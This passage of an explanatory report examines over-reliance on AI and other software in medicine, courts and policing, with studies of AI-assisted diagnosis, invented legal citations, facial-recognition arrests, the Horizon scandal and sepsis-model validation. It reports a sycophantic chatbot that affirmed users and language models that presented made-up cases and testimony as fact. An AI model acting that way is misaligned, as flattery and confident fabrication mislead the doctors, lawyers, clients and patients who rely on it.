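Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role. Decision-maker ranked fourth in their own accounts but first in the data, while deliberator ranked second in their accounts and second to last in the data. One donor wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said the amount was about right. The trainee doctors who said they consulted a model only to test their own view may have been right, but these results are a reason to check how they actually used it.

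### What prompts these requests?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask more of an AI because they see it differently from a person. In their experiment, 520 people discussed a decision with either a chatbot or what they believed was another participant, which was really a language model playing a human. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the chatbot and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. But in the first messages, which people wrote before seeing any reply, the shares did not differ significantly (29.7% and 26.4%). The gap therefore opened during the conversation, and differences in how the two partners replied may have caused much of it. People who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to make oracle requests, though this is only a correlation.

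Better evidence about the effect of the model's behavior comes from Cheng and colleagues' re-analysis of messages from a three-week study. The study randomly assigned 1,015 people to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed them, a contrarian one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the contrarian one, and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but random assignment makes it likely that the chatbots' behavior caused it. The contrarian chatbot had a similar effect to the sycophantic one, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Both gave more verdicts than the balanced chatbot did, which may have taught people to ask for them.

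If so, the choice of model matters too. When Cheng and colleagues ran the same prompts through several models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave verdicts more often than any other model family. On the ThoughtTrace prompts, small open models generally gave fewer verdicts than the large commercial ones.

None of these figures measures the rate of over-reliance. Skitka could count her students' errors because the gauges showed the right answer, but there is no comparable way to check whether someone should leave a job or forgive a friend. A person who asks a chatbot to decide and then follows its advice may have chosen well, and may have had good reason to hand over the decision. There is only weak evidence that people who ask for a verdict are swayed by it. In the experiment with 520 people, those who made at least one oracle request shifted further on their decision by the end of the conversation, but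 they may have been less settled to begin with.

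## How much damage does wrong advice do in medicine, courts and policing?

A diagnosis often has a known correct answer, so researchers can plant an error in a model's medical advice and measure how much worse doctors do. This gives an estimate of the harm from a single wrong answer. The total harm also depends on how often models are wrong in ordinary use and on what then happens to the patient, client or suspect. Evidence about those consequences comes mostly from court records and press reports.

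### Planted errors in medical advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis in 2025 and published it in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI each worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, or ignore it. The researchers randomly assigned one group to get sound advice on every case and the other to get advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors on three of the six. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

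The group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases had faulty advice, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if scores on the other three were unaffected.

Part of this gap is probably the benefit of sound advice, which the lower-scoring group didn't get on three cases, rather than harm from wrong advice. A third group with no model would show how far wrong advice pushed physicians below their unaided level. The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because everyone had it. It does show that trained physicians who were free to ignore the model were still vulnerable to its errors.

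Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection, that wrong information may have the same effect whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. A physician who reads a confident note attributing a patient's chest pain to acid reflux may be misled just as easily if a senior doctor wrote it. If so, the trial measured the effect of misinformation, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

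To separate automation bias from the general effect of wrong advice, researchers would need a control group that gets the same wrong text but believes a colleague wrote it. If physicians who believed a model wrote it did worse, the difference would be automation bias. Both groups would also need some correct advice, because physicians might follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and might gain as much from its right answers as they lost from its wrong ones.

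Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment gives the objection some support, since a human analyst described as well tested swayed people more than an AI described the same way. But the participants were members of the public, and physicians may treat a colleague's opinion differently.

A misdiagnosis harms the patient just as much if a colleague's advice would have caused the same mistake. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. If physicians accept any plausible note, whoever wrote it, teaching them about the particular weaknesses of AI would help less. Qazi's group has since tested one kind of remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

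### Experts reading images

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample, partly to judge whether a genetic test on it will work. If they overestimate, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumor DNA and get a false negative, which can lead to the wrong treatment.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI program's prediction next to each image. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half the set. The predictions were the program's actual output, and they were highly accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

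The program helped on average. Without the time limit, the specialists' mean error was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the program. With the time limit, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with the program.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the program, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. In 29 others, a specialist switched from wrong to right after seeing a correct one. These switches did slightly more harm than good to decisions about whether a sample was fit for sequencing, even though the estimates became more accurate overall. This is possible because an estimate can improve a lot without crossing 25%, and only crossing it changes the decision.

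Some of these changes might have happened without the program. Such estimates vary a good deal, so the same person could say 22% one day and 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the program, so we can't subtract this ordinary variation. On the other hand, the 7% is a share of all the estimates. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases where the specialist was right at first and the program was wrong.

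Because the specialists answered in percentages, Rosbach and colleagues could also test for anchoring, which was not possible in Skitka's cockpit experiments. They fitted a statistical model in which the final estimate is a blend of the specialist's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the program's prediction, with a weight of 0.44. With these weights, a specialist who had said 20% alone and then saw a prediction of 40% would end up at about 29%, past the 25% threshold, without ever accepting the program's figure.

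Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice a weight of about 50% is generally rational when the advice is independent and well intentioned, so the specialists' 0.44 isn't a mistake in itself. But they also moved towards the program's predictions when those were poor, though less strongly. Part of the 0.44 may not reflect the program's influence, because its prediction and a specialist's second look at the image both depend on how many tumor cells are there. The two would tend to agree even if the specialist never saw the prediction.

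The specialists gave the program's prediction a weight of 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. They gave up right answers 19 times in each condition, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to establish whether time pressure makes these errors larger. More experienced specialists relied on the program somewhat less.

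Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the radiology experiment mentioned earlier that began with ten correct suggestions in a row. The 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. After the first ten images, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the other 40.

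| Experience of the radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results can't be compared directly with the much lower 7% in pathology, because the two figures have different denominators. The right-hand column covers only images with a wrong suggestion, and includes radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category without any help. The pathologists had also given their own answers two weeks before they saw the program's, while the radiologists saw the suggestion while deciding. A radiologist who picks a neighboring BI-RADS category has not necessarily missed a cancer. The objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also applies here, since nobody gave the radiologists the same wrong suggestions attributed to a colleague.

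### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed citations invented by AI models many times since June 2023, when a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in Mata v. Avianca over a brief that cited cases made up by ChatGPT. Citations are easy to check, so the difficulty of checking cannot be the only reason people over-rely on models.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinations in legal filings. Hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The database held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November 2026 for the ABA Journal article *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

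Most entries from the United States don't involve lawyers. When Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, and the median recorded sum was $3,000. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection of confirmed and suspected incidents. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64% of its 100 entries under people or companies without a lawyer, a category that also includes lawyers acting for themselves. Lee warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors.

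The pace of new cases may be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Some of it could also be due to a delay in decisions reaching the database.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from appearing before it for two years (The Irish Times, *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions*, 2026). Her AI-drafted submissions cited cases that did not exist, invented paragraphs of genuine judgments, and genuine judgments that contradicted her argument. An opponent can quickly discover that a case does not exist by searching for it, but has to read a genuine judgment to learn that it contradicts the argument it is cited for.

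Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, took on the appeal of a man serving life for murder. He gave ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", but his brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 in September 2026, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. A public defender has taken over the appeal, which was still pending at the time of the report. Because the court caught the false testimony, the known harm to the client is a delay and a change of lawyer.

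The client in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in New York, lost the whole case in February 2026 after his lawyer filed false citations. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in the lawyer's brief were invented. The lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. He filed false citations twice more after the court questioned the first brief. In October 2026, the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

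Over-reliance explains only part of this case. The lawyer kept filing unchecked citations after a court had warned him. The judge found bad faith because the lawyer either knew his citations were unsound or avoided finding out.

Courts can also rely on material that AI has made up. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a temporary order that a federal judge in Mississippi issued against a state law on teaching about diversity. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and reassigned the case to another judge. An order takes effect when the judge issues it, so the parties can't challenge its errors beforehand as they can with an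 opponent's brief.

Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Lee says he was wrong to expect that better technology would have largely solved the problem by now. They can't settle the disagreement by counting entries in a database like Charlotin's, because it includes a case only if the person who filed it missed the error and somebody else caught it. Charlotin's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, says it doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

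For example, suppose a model gives the lawyers in one city 100 invented citations. The lawyers are careful and catch 90 before filing, and judges and opponents catch half of the rest, so five come to light. In another city, a better model produces only ten invented citations, but the lawyers are careless and catch none. Judges and opponents again catch half, so the public record also shows five. Nobody counts the errors that lawyers delete before filing, so court cases can show how bad the consequences get but not how often people follow a wrong output.

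### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs. The software typically returns a list of the most similar faces, even if the suspect's photograph is not in the collection. An innocent person who closely resembles the suspect can therefore appear near the top.

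*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), by the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, describes how a wrong facial recognition match led to Robert Williams's arrest. A man stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, and the state police ran a blurry still from the shop's camera through their software, which matched it to Williams's driver's license photograph. The state police warned Detroit in their report that the match was an investigative lead and not a reason to arrest anyone. Detectives then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor, who picked him even though she had seen the theft only on video. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

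The detectives checked the software's match by having a woman compare six photographs with the video, but this check wasn't independent of the software. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone making the same comparison would be likely to pick him too. Her choice seemed to corroborate the match but added little new evidence. Checking whether Williams had an alibi, or where his phone had been, would have tested the match independently.

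Police sometimes give too little weight to contrary evidence in plain view. In 2023, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although the woman in the security video did not look pregnant. Here too, the software had produced the match, and the victim had then picked Woodruff's photograph from a set. The case fits poorly with Skitka's conclusion that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually not looked for contrary evidence. It resembles an investigation in which police have already settled on a suspect, which also happens without software.

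*Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), a Washington Post investigation, identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Eight is a minimum, because police don't always tell defendants that they used facial recognition, and someone who never learns of the match can't challenge it. The number of searches and the number of wrong matches that detectives discarded are also unknown. Even a full count would need to be compared with investigations that didn't use the software, because mistaken witnesses led to wrongful arrests long before it existed.

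### The Horizon prosecutions

By far the largest of these cases involved ordinary accounting software. In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them. When Horizon showed more money than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

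In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The software was harder to challenge because courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had instead required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it.

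A defendant could overturn the presumption only with evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and records of known bugs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that Horizon had caused a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more information about the system's faults. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and their pleas made Horizon look more reliable than it was.

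Misplaced faith in a computer explains only part of this. Some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about faults that they did not disclose to defendants, and the Court of Appeal strongly criticized the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose properly. Judges and jurors are a clearer example of over-reliance, since they accepted Horizon's figures without evidence that the system was sound. But the law required them to start by assuming it was, and they could not have checked the figures themselves.

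The presumption was still in force when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence, from January to April 2025, on whether to change it. A return to the old rule would mean proving that a computer worked even when nobody seriously doubts it, as with most text messages. Paul Marshall and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, suggest a compromise in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The side that relies on a computer record would first have to disclose known bugs, error logs and similar documents. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents gave reason for doubt.

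## What does validation before release establish?

A hospital can test a prediction model on its own patients before doctors rely on it, whereas subpostmasters could not test Horizon. Researchers have repeatedly run such tests on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Their results for one widely used model range from strong to no better than chance, largely because the studies used different patients, definitions of sepsis and cut-off times.

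### Four kinds of test

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. It can rule out overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training cases and does badly on new ones. External validation tests the model on data from other places and can show that it works there too. Researchers usually do both with old records, which may include entries that staff made too late for a live system to use.

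In a silent run, the hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the predictions from clinicians. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, this can test the model's accuracy on incoming cases, data compatibility, and the software's speed and reliability. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they can't influence treatment or the record of who fell ill, but the run also can't show what clinicians would do with them.

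A randomized trial of outcomes can show whether patients benefit. Researchers randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without the model, then compare deaths, complications or time in hospital. Random assignment makes it unlikely that any difference arose because one group was healthier or because care was improving anyway. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists an early study of how clinicians use the model, then the randomized trial, then surveillance.

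A developer might call a model "validated" after any of these tests. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly take the word as approval for clinical use, even though many models that have undergone some form of validation still perform poorly.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and triggers an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called its first independent validation. They compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical center, using a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

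| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, was 83% (29,775 of 35,903). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so about seven in eight alerts were false.

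Patients without an alert had a 95% chance of not having sepsis, only slightly higher than the 93% for all hospitalizations. Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with about 7% overall.

Unlike all these figures, the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic's internal documents and its work with other health systems.

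Epic objected to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to screen broadly, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. This is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases, and it would have left the AUC unchanged.

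Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had cited the same patients, who did not get antibiotics promptly, as evidence that the model added little. These patients made up 7% of those with sepsis, and a hospital would have had to investigate about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and less useful to hospitals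 and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition" (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

### Sepsis or the doctors' suspicions?

How Epic defines the onset of sepsis matters because a warning is most useful before clinicians suspect the disease. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

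| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the bottom row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria. Before those orders, an alert was almost useless, because flagged patients were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients overall.

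The likely explanation is label leakage, as Kamran and colleagues call it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the Epic model used antibiotics as an input. The score could rise because the doctor was already worried. The doctor might then take the high score as a second opinion, although it partly reflected their own suspicion.

Accuracy fell partly because hospitals know less about patients early in their stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only predictions from before treatment orders. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that both causes contributed. Orders are only a rough sign that clinicians suspect sepsis, and the study covered a single medical center. Still, the study gives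 good reason to doubt that this version helped Michigan's clinicians find sepsis sooner.

A model that reads images can depend on hospital routine too. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes one that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the model's developers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched patients on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. Internal validation had not revealed this dependence.

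### The successor to Epic's model

These results apply to the first version of the Epic model. Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

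Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both this study and the critical one from 2021. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second version's AUC still ranged from about 0.80 to 0.90.

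Most alerts would still be false. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) ranged from 13% to 26%. This share depends heavily on how common sepsis is. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and the specificity was 96%, but only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis because it occurred in 1.8% of visits. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis because it occurred in 6.4% of visits.

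Those figures count each visit once, but a nurse sees repeated scores during a visit. Wong and colleagues calculate that, depending on the health system, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts reduces interruptions but does not make any single alert more accurate.

The sensitivity figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, though patients who already have sepsis on arrival may not need a prediction.

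Wong and colleagues tested the new version while it was sending live alerts, which could have inflated its measured accuracy. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as infected only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, so a large effect is unlikely.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a better check from Massachusetts. The researchers trained the second version of Epic's model on records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, then ran it during 198,494 visits with its scores hidden from clinicians. Its AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, within the range from the live sites. For the same scores and patients, the AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's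 and 0.85 under the one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epic was therefore right that the choice of definition matters, although these differences are smaller than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures for the first version.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis were not significantly less accurate. That holds for predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Lactate was the most common first order in Kamran's study, so it may often be the earliest recorded sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. At the four health systems in Wong's study, accuracy hardly fell for predictions made before that order. The new version probably gives doctors some warning they do not already have,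 but the amount seems to vary between hospitals.

### Sepsis Watch outside Duke

Duke University's hospitals developed their own model, Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system, in 2020 and 2021. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy does not depend on Duke's patients or records.

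Sepsis Watch isn't necessarily better than Epic's second version, because the Summa test covered only emergency departments, where sepsis seems easier to predict. In Dutta's silent run, Epic's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. Comparing the two models fairly would require running both on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

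The Summa study was external but not fully independent, because several of its authors had worked on Sepsis Watch at Duke. It also used past records, so it can't show whether staff at Summa would have acted on the alerts.

### Why a validation result expires

A validation result applies to one version of a model, one population and one period. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of the first version of Epic's sepsis model has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. Some of that range comes from differences in method, and some from differences in patients. Across nine hospitals, the first version did worse where there were more cases of sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital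 factors*.

A model's accuracy also changes as patients and treatments change, which is called drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted 56 deaths per 1,000 operations, and there were 41. By the end it predicted 76, and there were 28. Its AUC showed no steady decline, because it could still rank patients by risk even while greatly overstating that risk. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem, and a surgeon who believed the predictions might have turned away patients who could safely have had the operation.

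Using a model can cause drift. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining the model on those records may teach it to give similar patients lower scores. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes a related feedback loop, in which Duke's Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis.

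Updating a model can correct drift, but the updated model needs new tests. Each hospital can train its own model with Epic's second version, so hospitals on the same release have different models. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in their silent run, but the run lasted less than six months.

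### Evidence that patients benefit

Even an accurate model may not help patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's sepsis model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the odds could have fallen because the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases. For example, if 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die, diagnosing 50 more mild cases, none of them fatal, lowers the death rate from 20% to about 13% without saving anyone. A randomized trial could avoid this error by counting deaths among all the patients assigned to each group, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used Epic's model.

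Trials of this kind are rare across medical AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to December 5, 2025. A search of a trial registry and a database of medical papers linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, complications or readmissions. One reason is that the FDA authorizes many devices on evidence that they are equivalent to existing ones, as *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* explains.

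These counts don't show that the other devices are inaccurate or untested. A developer may have given the FDA unpublished results, and the search could have missed a paper that did not name the product. A program that only measures the size of an organ on a scan may not need a trial that counts deaths. But for most of these devices, a doctor will find no published trial that tests whether patients do better.

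## Why do good test results fail to predict what happens with users?

Many tests give a chatbot a complete and orderly description of a problem, but a worried user may forget to mention a symptom such as a stiff neck. The chatbot has only what the user types, whereas a sepsis model works from hospital records both in a test and on the ward.

### A trial with 1,298 people

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the difference between models' test results and their results with users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). The 1,298 participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language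 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, any other source they liked. Most of the control group used a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named the right condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Mahdi says that people who used search engines named the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than chatbot users.

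The drop was smaller for the course of action, partly because the models on their own chose the wrong one in more than four cases out of ten.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems in participants' conversations with the models. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and Mahdi says people tend to give details a few at a time. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different descriptions. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek immediate care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Finally, many replies mixed good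 and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

Some participants did badly because they ignored a correct diagnosis. This is the opposite of over-reliance, which led Qazi's physicians to accept planted errors. A warning to trust chatbots less might have helped the person with the "terrible headache" but harmed these participants.

Participants were also acting out a written scenario. A person with a real headache can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to keep asking. The three models were among the best available in late 2024, but the newer models that have replaced them may be better at asking for missing details or less sensitive to wording. The triage studies below used newer models but had no human participants, so they can't show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed.

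### How many emergencies did ChatGPT Health miss?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that, among other things, advises people how soon to see a doctor. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage) in 51.6% of emergencies.

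The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of these 60 cases, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level for each case.

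Only four of the cases were clear emergencies, and they came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health answered 16 variants of each case, and 33 of its 64 responses recommended care that was not urgent enough. These included 28 of the 32 responses about asthma but only five of the 32 about ketoacidosis.

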